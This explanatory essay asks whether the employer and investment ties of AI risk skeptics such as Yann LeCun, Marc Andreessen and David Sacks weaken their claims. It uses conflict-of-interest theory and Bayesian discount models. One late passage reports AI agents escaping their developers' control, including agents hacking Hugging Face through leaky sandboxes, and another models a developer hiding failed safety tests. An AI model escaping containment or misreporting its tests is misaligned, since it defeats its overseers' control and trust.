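# Employer and Investment Ties of Prominent AI Risk Skeptics as Evidence of Motive

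## What the accusation says and whom it is aimed at

Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An AI risk skeptic is someone who thinks the danger is negligible, remote or overstated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

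Several of the most prominent skeptics make money from AI. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), was chief AI scientist at Meta before he founded his own company. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backs AI startups. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026 and still advises President Trump. Critics make an accusation of motive, claiming that these skeptics say or believe what they do because it pays.

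### What the skeptics claim

Some of what they say concerns the technology itself. Digital Trends reported that LeCun, at a Meta event in Paris, told the BBC that AI would not take over the world and called the idea "a projection of human nature on machines". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes him at length arguing that evolution gave people their desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such a desire into a machine. He adds that a robot would destroy everything between itself and a cup of coffee only if designers brilliant enough to build it were careless enough to leave out every obvious safeguard. In a 2023 essay of nearly 7,000 words, Andreessen argues briefly that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone, because it is not alive. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply in the newsletter of the rival venture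 firm Point Nine, complained that Andreessen offered nothing more on the issue itself.

Other claims are about policy. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants product liability, meaning lawsuits after harm has occurred, to discipline AI companies, and opposes requiring officials to approve models beforehand. He also defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These positions do not follow from the claim about technology. A person could believe that the catastrophic risk is real but that an approval regime would do nothing to reduce it, or believe that the risk is imaginary and still want strict rules against discrimination by algorithms.

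The skeptics also question their opponents' motives, the same accusation that others make against them. In October 2023, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He believed they wanted regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms bend the rules to their own advantage. When AI executives forecast mass job losses in 2026, he advised people not to listen to CEOs because "they have a vested interest" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off new calls for AI reform, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

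### The ties and what they reward

In this debate, a tie is anything that gives a person money or standing from AI. Ties take several forms, not all of which reward the same opinions.

An employee paid in salary and shares benefits when the company sells more and spends less on compliance, which is a financial reason to hold that its products are safe and that regulators should hold back. But much depends on what the company sells. A firm that sells its most advanced model on the strength of its abilities may profit from talk of danger, since a dangerous product also seems impressive, and from licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. LeCun's complaint about CEOs concerns this second incentive.

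Fund holdings create a different incentive. Andreessen's firm invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten in 2023, according to figures TIME took from The Information. An investor with that many holdings does not need any particular model to win, but benefits when many young companies have cheap access to good models and low legal costs. Such an investor therefore gains fairly directly from opposing approval regimes and supporting open models, but only indirectly from skepticism about extinction, insofar as fear of extinction leads to regulation.

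A founder's stake is narrower because it depends on a single technical approach. If a startup is building an alternative to large language models (systems trained mainly to predict text), its founder gains when investors decide that language models have reached their limits. Anyone who believes this also has less reason to fear language models. A board seat brings a duty to the company and often shares or fees. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, treats a continuing relationship of this sort as more serious than a one-time grant or gift.

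A public official with holdings is the most troubling case by Thompson's criteria, which include how much discretion the person has and how little anyone can review the result. An official can act directly, while a commentator with shares has to persuade someone before the shares move. *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks* (Kaloi, 2026) describes a September 2026 report in the newspaper that White House officials had privately looked into whether Sacks could profit personally from blocking regulation.

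A company can benefit from giving away an open-weight model. It usually earns its money elsewhere, from advertising, cloud computing or hardware, and cheap AI makes those businesses more valuable. Free models also undercut rivals who charge for access, and outside developers improve them and build tools that the company can use. Startups benefit because they avoid the cost of training a model from scratch. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks gave the examples of Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which both took the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so anyone who thinks a model might help cause a catastrophe has a strong reason to oppose its release. A company that depends on releases therefore has a strong reason to hope that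 such people are wrong.

### Conflict of interest as a description of a situation

The best available vocabulary for discussing financial ties comes from medicine, which has argued about them for decades. Much later work starts from the definition in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993). It describes a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest, typically money, tends to have undue influence on how professionals judge their primary one, such as doing what is best for a patient or producing sound research (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine adopted a close variant that refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*). The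 legal scholar Marc Rodwin objects in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that law and public policy had a clear definition long before.

The Institute holds that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone, so finding one is a judgment about the situation, not the person. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and policies focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because they assume it corrupts more. The committee also explained that such policies do not examine motives because outsiders can rarely establish them, and a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. People with a conflict often ask others to judge their work and ignore their finances. The committee answered that many people affected by a professional decision cannot judge the work, or cannot do so until the damage is done.

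In AI, this applies easily to a scientist advising the public or an official making policy, since both have a recognised duty that money could interfere with. It fits an investor less well. Andreessen's professional duty is to the people whose money he manages, and an essay praising AI does not obviously violate it. The essay may still deserve the caution that readers apply to any seller.

### Four steps from a tie to a discount

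The full accusation has four parts.

1. The tie exists.
2. The tie rewards this particular conclusion.
3. The tie influenced what the person says or believes.
4. The claim is therefore less credible, or false.

Each step of the accusation needs its own evidence. Company announcements and financial disclosures can establish a tie, although machine learning researchers have been lax about recording them. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three papers, while about 15–20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged an industry connection. Showing that the tie rewards the conclusion requires an argument about how the business makes money. Influence is much harder to show,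 because that requires some idea of what the person would have said without the tie. Thompson treats influence as a separate matter, holding that once stock options have actually distorted a judgment, the offence is no longer simply a conflict of interest. As for the last step, a tie that makes a claim less credible does not show that the claim is false.

Yampolskiy's paper is an early general statement of the charge, and more careful than many that followed. It sorts skeptics into groups, including people without expertise, AI experts who have not studied safety, people who have not read the literature and, last, those "With Conflict of Interest and Bias." Yampolskiy lists what AI developers stand to lose (career, reputation, funding, stock options) and what they fear would follow if they conceded any danger, from slower progress to an outright ban. He calls the conflict "unquestionable"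 and writes that any ethics panel would flag it.

That much is persuasive, but it covers only the tie and the reward. For influence, Yampolskiy relies on analogy. He points out that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies denied the link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better". The comparison shows that an industry can behave this way. Showing that AI researchers are doing so would take further evidence, such as internal documents that contradict public statements, and the paper offers no such evidence about any named skeptic. Yampolskiy answers LeCun's argument about the coffee robot without mentioning LeCun's employer. He cites research suggesting that drives such as self-preservation emerge in goal-directed systems for game-theoretic and economic reasons, which is the right sort of reply. He is less careful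 when he discusses companies that disparage their competitors' safety methods to promote their own. He writes that "such motivated skepticism should be dismissed", which rejects the criticism because of its motive alone. To his credit, he discloses that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished.

Press coverage tends to point out the conflict of interest and leave readers to draw the conclusion. 80 Level, a news site for game developers, called LeCun's conflict "too apparent to ignore". Fortune (2023) noted in passing that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen invests in, and TIME found it unsurprising that he was selling a future "in which he is heavily invested". Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco's Playbook* (2023) predicted that technology executives "will no doubt" use research from experts with corporate links, which presents the influence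 as obvious. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) makes a different charge against Sacks, that he steered policy to benefit industry. Because that charge concerns his conduct, one could test it against the record of decisions without settling what he privately believes.

The accusation is also made against those who warn about AI risk. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, reverses the tobacco comparison, arguing that cigarette makers sowed doubt about present harms, whereas AI companies flood the debate with future ones. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, though he allowed that Amodei's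 concern might be genuine. If commercial interest can explain both alarm at one AI company and calm at another, a match between opinion and interest is easy to find and proves rather little.

### Insincerity, motivated reasoning and self-selection

Suppose the match is real. There are at least three ways it could have come about, and accusers seldom say which they mean.

A skeptic accused of having a motive may be insincere, saying in public what they do not believe, or sincere but biased. Psychologists call the second motivated reasoning, which is honest thinking that drifts towards the conclusion the thinker would like to be true. Yampolskiy's paper invokes both without separating them. The oil companies it mentions knew better and were insincere. But it also quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding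 it, which describes someone who really does not see it. The difference matters because a denial of bad faith answers only the charge of insincerity. Hagendorff and Meding note that conflicts of interest often work below awareness and that people justify their conclusions afterwards. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because biased people do not know that anything has changed.

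The remaining possibility is self-selection, in which people choose work or investments that fit views they already hold. Somebody who thinks AI is safe and useful will be happier building it, while somebody who expects it to kill everyone may go into safety research or stay away. Field's survey of 111 AI experts found that those who saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent were more likely to work as safety researchers, but a one-time survey cannot show whether the opinion or the job came first. The order is also hard to establish for LeCun. HEC Paris records him saying, while still at Meta, that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, "despite what people with financial interests claim". He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to form a startup, according to Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*,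 so that belief, at least, did not begin with his founder's stake.

In cases of pure self-selection, the opinion came before the tie, so the reward did not influence it. A poll of AI company employees would still be a poor guide to expert opinion in general, because people who found the danger convincing may never have applied. The explanations can also combine. A person might join a company because its work seemed safe, then find it harder to take contrary evidence seriously after some years of accumulating stock options. Statements from before the tie began would help to identify self-selection, and private remarks that contradict public ones would point to insincerity. Motivated reasoning is the hardest to detect, because the only sign may be a change of mind that follows a change of interest, and new evidence can also cause such a change.

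## When an interest lowers the weight of a claim

Influence is the hardest of the four steps to prove, but a listener does not have to prove it before discounting a claim. A fair chance that money affected what someone said is reason enough to rely less on their word. How much less depends on how likely the influence is and whether the listener was relying on the speaker's word at all.

### Testimony and argument

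Testimony is a claim that a listener accepts at least partly because of who made it. An argument offers reasons that the listener can check without trusting the speaker. Suppose a factory chemist tells a visitor that a white powder is harmless. If the visitor takes her word for it, the visitor should care that she owns shares in the factory. If she hands over a sample and the visitor's own laboratory finds that it is table salt, her shares no longer matter, because the visitor doesn't have to rely on her word.

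Courts treat testimony and argument differently. A lawyer may ask whether a witness is being paid, is related to the defendant or stands to gain from the verdict, because the jury has to decide whether to believe the witness. The lawyer is also paid, often by someone with a great deal at stake, but that doesn't refute the closing speech, because the jury has heard the same evidence and can judge whether the speech follows from it. The lawyer's fee would become relevant if they began describing what they had personally seen at the scene.

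Expert witnesses fall in between, because they give reasons but a jury can check few of them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) points out that an expert whom defence lawyers hire regularly has an economic interest in testifying strongly at each trial, because their reputation as a defence witness depends on it.

Public statements about AI also usually mix arguments that readers can check with claims that most must take on trust. Readers can weigh LeCun's argument about evolution against the research that Yampolskiy cites, without any opinion of LeCun. But LeCun also assumes that engineers would put in the obvious safeguards and that the safeguards would work, which few readers can judge. Those who accept this assumption are probably trusting a Turing Award winner who has spent decades building such systems, so a financial tie is relevant to it but hardly relevant to the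 argument about evolution.

### Why a cause is not a refutation

In his well-known essay "Bulverism", which Futility Closet (2023) excerpts and dates to 1941, C. S. Lewis objects to explaining why opponents hold a view instead of answering it. He imagines that he has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Anyone who suspects this is wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying Lewis's psychology won't show whether it is right. If the sum is wrong, it may then be interesting to ask why he got it wrong. Lewis named the habit of skipping this check after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at five heard his mother dismiss a correct statement about triangles by saying "you say that because you are a man".

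Lewis's rule that one must show an error before explaining it is right for sums. It is less helpful when a fund manager tells investors that their fund has a large balance but will not show them the books. With no sum to work through, the investors can only consider how honest and competent the manager is, and what the manager would lose by admitting that the money had gone. If they followed Lewis's rule, they would have no way to judge the claim when they most need to be careful.

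Lewis granted that reasons are causes of belief, though of a special kind. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he complains that the Bulverist claims to have reasons for his own beliefs but attributes his opponent's to mere causes. Roger White's *You just believe that because* (2010) gives an example of a cause that is also a reason. White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and also supports it, since Owen is usually a boy's name.

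The charge that a scientist thinks AI is safe "because he works at Meta" can mean two things. He may have learned from the job how the systems behave, how often they fail and how far they are from acting on their own, which would be a good reason for his belief. The job also pays him, but his salary is not evidence that the systems are safe. An accuser who only mentions the job has not shown which of these explains his belief.

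### What logicians allow

Logic textbooks call this sort of attack a circumstantial ad hominem. According to Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, they describe it as an allegation that a self-interested motive or dogmatic bias lies behind an opponent's position, and they class it as a fallacy of relevance. That classification is correct if the opponent has given an argument, but not if the opponent has asked to be taken at their word, because their reliability is then relevant.

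Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, call an attack on someone's interests the "bias type". They prefer to reserve "circumstantial" for attacks that allege an inconsistency, such as a smoker advising others not to smoke. The bias type is nearly the opposite complaint, that the speaker's opinions fit the speaker's interests too well. In their main example, a discussion of acid rain, Wilma argues that reports of the damage are exaggerated and that acting on them would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think that if she had not mentioned this, Bob has made a reasonable contribution that shifts the burden of proof, so Wilma now has to do more to be believed.

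But Wilma must be able to meet that burden. She could concede that her opinion is what people would expect from a coal director, and add that an independent agency has recently reached the same conclusion. Bob would be wrong to refuse to listen. In the extreme version, which Krabbe and Walton call "poisoning the well", the attacker claims that nothing the other person says can ever be trusted. They hold that this is always a fallacy in a discussion meant to settle a disagreement on its merits. In less extreme cases, the usual mistake is to treat a fair point as decisive. Similarly, Walton later came to regard fallacies of this kind as corruptions of perfectly good arguments, according to Scientific American.

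Wilma also faces what Krabbe and Walton call the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out to them. If she says acid rain is a minor problem, her critics call her biased. If she says it is serious, they can ask why she works for a coal company. People at AI companies face the same dilemma. If they call the technology safe, they face accusations of bias, and if they call it dangerous, they have to explain why they are building it.

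Goldman approaches the matter from the position of a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot settle the question alone. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice could use:

- the arguments that the experts give;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- how third parties rate them, including through credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman's rule about interests is cautious. If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for preferring either, the novice should trust the other expert more. He adds that interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out, which is true and may partly explain why they take up so much of public debate. All of his conditions are demanding. In the dispute over AI risk, people on both sides have something to gain, and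 there is usually other evidence to look at. Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence.

### How much to discount

A simple calculation shows roughly how large the discount should be. Let H be a claim that a listener cannot check, for instance that an AI system could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. Suppose an expert with no stake in the matter studies H and asserts either H or its opposite, asserting H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the expert's assertion of H supports H, is then 0.8/0.2 = 4.

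The listener multiplies the odds they gave H beforehand by this ratio. Someone who thought H as likely as not started with odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

Now suppose that the expert has an interest in H, and let b be the chance that they would assert H regardless of what they found. With probability 1 − b they behave like the disinterested expert. The likelihood ratio becomes

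(b + 0.8(1 − b)) / (b + 0.2(1 − b)).

| Chance b of asserting H regardless | Chance of asserting H if it is true | Chance of asserting H if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief in H, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
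| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The ratio falls quickly at first. A one-in-ten chance that the expert would have said the same thing anyway lowers it from 4 to about 2.9. The disinterested expert's word was valuable mainly because such an expert seldom asserts H when it is false, and even a little bias makes that mistake noticeably more common. So critics are right that a tie can matter a good deal even if no one is thoroughly corrupt.

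The calculation doesn't depend on whether the expert is lying or sincerely biased, since both raise b. The distinction matters more for deciding whether to blame the expert.

At b = 1 the assertion has no evidential weight and the listener is back at 0.5. The ratio never drops below 1, so in this model an interest can remove all the weight of a claim but cannot turn it into evidence for the opposite. Somebody who decides to ignore everything Andreessen says about extinction should return to the estimate of the risk they held before reading him, not a higher one. Much rhetoric about motives misses this and treats the exposure of a paid skeptic as evidence of the danger.

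The result assumes that b is the same whether H is true or false. But a company that knows its product is harmful may deny it more insistently than a company with nothing to hide, which is roughly what people think the tobacco companies did. In the most extreme case, the expert is unbiased if H is true and always asserts H if it is false. The ratio is then 0.8, and hearing the assertion should lower the listener's belief in H from 0.5 to about 0.44, a small shift for such a drastic assumption. With these numbers, and an expert who is unbiased if H is true, the assertion counts against H only if the expert has more than a 75% chance of making it regardless when H is false. Anyone who treats the assertion as evidence against H therefore needs evidence that the speaker knew of the danger.

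A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker's interests if people believed it. In the model, an expert with a stake in H asserts the opposite only when that stake does not determine what they say, which happens with probability 1 − b. The chance of hearing the opposite is therefore 0.8(1 − b) if H is false and 0.2(1 − b) if H is true. The factor 1 − b cancels, so the ratio is 4 in favour of the opposite for any b below 1. A listener who initially gave H a probability of 0.5 should lower it to 0.2, just as if the expert had no stake.

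A statement against the speaker's interest can be hard to recognise. A chief executive's warning about the company's own product may look like one and still be good for business. Whether the ratio of 4 applies depends on what actually benefits the speaker. Judging that takes some knowledge of the business, and an outsider may easily get it wrong.

### Speakers who share a tie

Several experts who agree are normally more persuasive than one. Two disinterested experts who reach their conclusions independently give a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, which raises a listener's probability from 0.5 to 0.94. Goldman shows that the increase from the second expert depends on this independence. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a listener has taken account of the guru's view, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, even though they are right exactly as often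 as the guru.

He then proves a more general result about two experts, X and Y, where X has already asserted H. Y's agreement adds support for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when H is false. If Y would agree with probability 0.8 in either case, the two probabilities cancel out of the likelihood ratio, and the listener should not change their confidence in H. The same is true if the probability is 0.4 in either case, so Y's agreement can be useless as evidence even if Y does not always follow X.

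A shared financial interest can have much the same effect. Suppose two experts work for a company that favors H, and there is a 0.5 chance that its position decides what both of them say. Otherwise they judge independently, and each is right 80% of the time, as disinterested experts would be. They both assert H with probability 0.82 if it is true and 0.52 if it is false, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. One expert alone would give 1.5, so the second adds almost nothing. With ten such experts all asserting H, the ratio falls to 1.1. Ten people judging independently with 80% accuracy would all be right only about one time in nine, so their complete agreement suggests that something other than the evidence produced it.

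This does not apply to everyone who earns money from AI. Employees of rival companies may each have a bias without having the same one. Goldman counts a scientist as partly independent of a colleague if the scientist listens to the colleague's reasons, looks for flaws in them and finds none. He is more worried about biases shared by a whole field, since a novice who consults more of its members will hear the same bias again. His example is a research community that exaggerates the strength of its evidence to attract funding. That could describe both people who build AI systems and people who get grants to study how those systems might kill everyone.

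### When a reader can check the argument

This arithmetic does not apply to an argument that a reader can check completely. Once the reader has verified the premises and seen that the conclusion follows, it makes no difference how likely the speaker was to assert it. The speaker's motive is still a reason to look harder for mistakes, because a speaker with an interest in the conclusion may have been less eager to find them.

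The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made a strong version of this argument in a 1993 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which he called conflict-of-interest rules a new McCarthyism in science. He wanted readers to judge research on its merits and feared that attention to authors' finances would lead them to judge the authors instead. This is sensible advice for a specialist who has a paper's data and methods at hand, but it is little use to the many people who, as the Institute of Medicine committee pointed out, cannot judge the work themselves. The comparison with McCarthyism also seems too strong for a rule that only requires authors to state their interests. It is fairer as a criticism of rules or habits that exclude authors because of those interests.

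A second difficulty for Rothman's position affects specialists too. An interested speaker can choose which true facts to present. Each fact may be accurate while the whole account is misleading, because the reader cannot check what the speaker left out.

Suppose a safe AI model passes each of ten safety tests with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.5, with each result independent of the others. If a neutral laboratory picks three tests in advance and the model passes them all, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 1.8³, or about 5.8, which should raise a reader's probability that the model is safe from 0.5 to 0.85. If the developer instead runs all ten tests and publishes three passes, the ratio is only about 1.06, because a safe model almost always passes at least three and a dangerous model does so about 95% of the time. The reader should then move only from 0.5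 to 0.51, even though the published results are true and anyone who repeated those tests on the same model would confirm them.

A reader who learned that the developer had run ten tests, and would have published any pass, could infer that the seven unpublished ones were failures. It therefore helps if researchers announce their tests beforehand and report all of them. Rivals and critics also help, since they have a motive to bring up whatever the developer left out. A campaigner can likewise mislead with a true fact, by showing the public one alarming conversation with a chatbot out of many thousands of dull ones.

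A writer's motive matters even to a reader who can check everything in an essay, but only as a reason to ask what is missing. For example, an essay that praises AI's benefits to medicine and education may describe them accurately and still give a poor idea of how they compare with the risks.

### When nobody outside can check

Much of the dispute over catastrophic risk concerns matters that most readers cannot check. The most familiar are technical judgments, such as whether a training method that makes today's models behave well will still work on much more capable ones. Specialists disagree about this, and a reader without their training may not even follow the evidence. Goldman calls such statements "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot determine whether they are true. He thinks novices can still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the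 other keeps leaving objections unanswered, it is reasonable to suspect that the first knows more. But he warns against reading much into quick and fluent answers, because coaching can produce them and people who speak for a living tend to be fluent whether or not they are right.

Forecasts are harder still, since nobody can check them when they are made. Some become easy to check later. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, which only an astronomer can predict now but anyone there on the day will be able to confirm. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things earns trust that a financial tie can't easily take away. Predictions about what AI systems will be able to do within two or three years can also be checked, so a skeptic who has said that some ability is far off can be shown to be right or wrong. But only a catastrophe would disprove a prediction that AI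 will never cause one, and until then each year without a catastrophe is roughly what many worried people would also have expected. A good record on shorter forecasts is some indirect evidence about this longer one, because a person might understand the technology very well and still misjudge how societies will use it.

The problem is sharpest with private company data, because the people who know most about an unreleased model, including what it did in tests and how often its safeguards failed, are usually employees of the company that wants to sell it. Listening only to outsiders can still be a mistake, since an insider's claim can be stronger evidence even when the company may have dictated it. Suppose that an insider, when not swayed by the company, asserts H with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the company decides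 the answer, in which case the insider asserts H whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.9. An outsider with no stake and little information, who asserts H with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, gives a ratio of only 1.5.

With a larger b the order reverses. At b = 0.75 the insider's ratio is about 1.3, which is lower than the ignorant outsider's. A listener can do better than relying on either by getting the data to someone competent who has no stake, for instance by giving independent testers access to the model before its release.

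### What could settle the size of the discount

The model requires an estimate of b, which nobody can measure for a particular person. A critic who assumes 0.9 for opponents and 0.1 for allies will get a result that confirms what the critic already believed. The model is useful only if the estimate rests on something other than dislike. Five questions can help with the estimate, and evidence could answer each of them.

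1. Did the view come before the tie? If somebody held an opinion for years before it could earn them anything, the tie did not create it, though it might have made the opinion harder to give up. Because of self-selection, this clears an individual more than it clears a company's staff as a group.

2. Does the view survive a change of interest? Someone who leaves a job, or sells the shares, and goes on saying the same thing gives a listener reason to lower b. The change has to be real. A person may keep some of the old shares, or move to a new company that rewards the same opinion, and pride can hold a view in place after the money has gone. If the view changes along with the interest, b should rise, unless new evidence appeared at about the same time that also moved people with no stake.

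3. Does the person ever speak against their interest? In the model, an expert with b = 1 never does, so one clear instance rules out the most cynical reading. It counts for most on a closely related subject. An investor who criticises a company in their own portfolio over its prices has shown some independence, but not necessarily about extinction.

4. Do people without the tie agree? If many competent people with nothing to gain have reached the same conclusion separately, a listener can rely on them, and the interested speaker's motives hardly matter. If nearly everyone who holds the view is paid by the same few companies, the suspicion is stronger, although it remains possible that those companies employ the people who know most.

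5. Can anyone check the claim? Where the answer is yes, checking is better than any estimate of b, and it is also better than the other four questions. Where the answer is no, it is worth finding out why. Some claims are about the distant future and cannot be checked by anybody, while others could be checked tomorrow if a company released its data.

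## Yann LeCun at Meta and after

LeCun has argued publicly about AI risk since at least 2019. In that time Meta changed its strategy, and he then left to found a company with different interests. Readers can therefore check whether his statements changed with his financial interests, which is impossible for a skeptic who has held one job throughout.

### His ties since 2013

LeCun had worked on neural networks for more than 25 years when he joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 as the founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR. At Bell Labs, he had built a system for reading handwritten digits that at one point processed 10–20% of all checks in the United States (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). He kept his professorship at New York University after joining Facebook, so he had another job to fall back on, though it presumably paid less.

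LeCun's position at Meta weakened in 2025. Meta's latest language model, Llama 4, had disappointed, and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wanted to release AI products quickly. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and put Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, and in November LeCun told Zuckerberg that he was leaving, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

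LeCun is executive chairman of his new company, AMI Labs, which is trying to build "world models", systems that use video and other sensory data to learn how the physical world behaves and predict what will happen next. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion and describes it as a bet against large language models.

LeCun has since moved into venture capital. On 10 July 2026 a new firm, Extelligence Invest, named him as a partner. *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours* (Dina, 2026) reports that he withdrew within about eight hours and that the firm scrapped the fund, citing undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds. In August he joined 224 Ventures, which has more than $100 million in assets and invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in young AI companies. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands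 with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that most of its investors are AI insiders. LeCun now has an investor's interest in AI startups generally, in addition to his founder's interest in one technical approach.

### What he said as the ties changed

LeCun's position on catastrophic risk has hardly changed. In September 2019, nearly six years after he joined Facebook, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published the article *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued, as LeCun often has, that intelligent machines need not share the human drive to dominate. He made the same argument in 2023, telling the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. Tangermann quotes the remark in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*.

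He also became blunter. In April 2023 he wrote that the only reason people were "hyperventilating" about AI risk was the myth of a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system dooms humanity the minute someone turns it on. In June he called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). When the Wall Street Journal asked him in 2024 whether people should be afraid of AI's future, he called the idea "complete B.S." He told the newspaper that language models were not as smart as a house cat and that people overrate them because they associate fluency with intelligence, TechSpot reported.

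LeCun did not soften these views after leaving Meta. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune almost a year after news of his departure, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The headline combines two answers. LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. In one of these, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blamed the incidents on bad human oversight and "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that AI built to proper safety standards would be safer than making jet aircraft, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

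LeCun began expressing doubts about language models soon after they drew wide public attention. In June 2023, a few months after Meta released its first Llama model, he predicted that large language models were a passing fad (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that in 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on them. By January 2026 he was a founder, and he said at Davos that language models would never achieve humanlike intelligence and that AI needed a completely different approach (Fortune, 2026).

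LeCun wrote in October 2023 that AI systems would become the repository of all human knowledge and culture. He argued that the platforms therefore had to be open and free for everyone to use and contribute to, or a few companies would control what people read and see. He accepted regulation of products, and thought it necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance, but opposed regulating research and development, especially through limits on computing power. In 2024 he also opposed SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models.

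Meta and AMI Labs do not benefit equally from these opinions.

| LeCun's claim | Value to Meta | Value to AMI Labs |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not wipe out humanity | Less pressure to restrict its products and model releases | Less pressure to restrict its research, though products may be years away |
| Regulators should leave open models alone | High while Meta was giving away Llama | Low, unless it releases models or builds on other people's |
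| Language models will not reach human-level intelligence | Mostly awkward, especially from 2025 | High, since its investors are paying for an alternative |
| The heads of rival companies exaggerate | Weakens the case for rules that could stop free releases | Helps it compete for money and staff |

### Meta's reasons for giving models away

Zuckerberg explained the business case for free releases in an open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He cited the usual benefits, such as improvements by outside developers, and a reason particular to Meta. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want the company to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, partly because more people could examine them.

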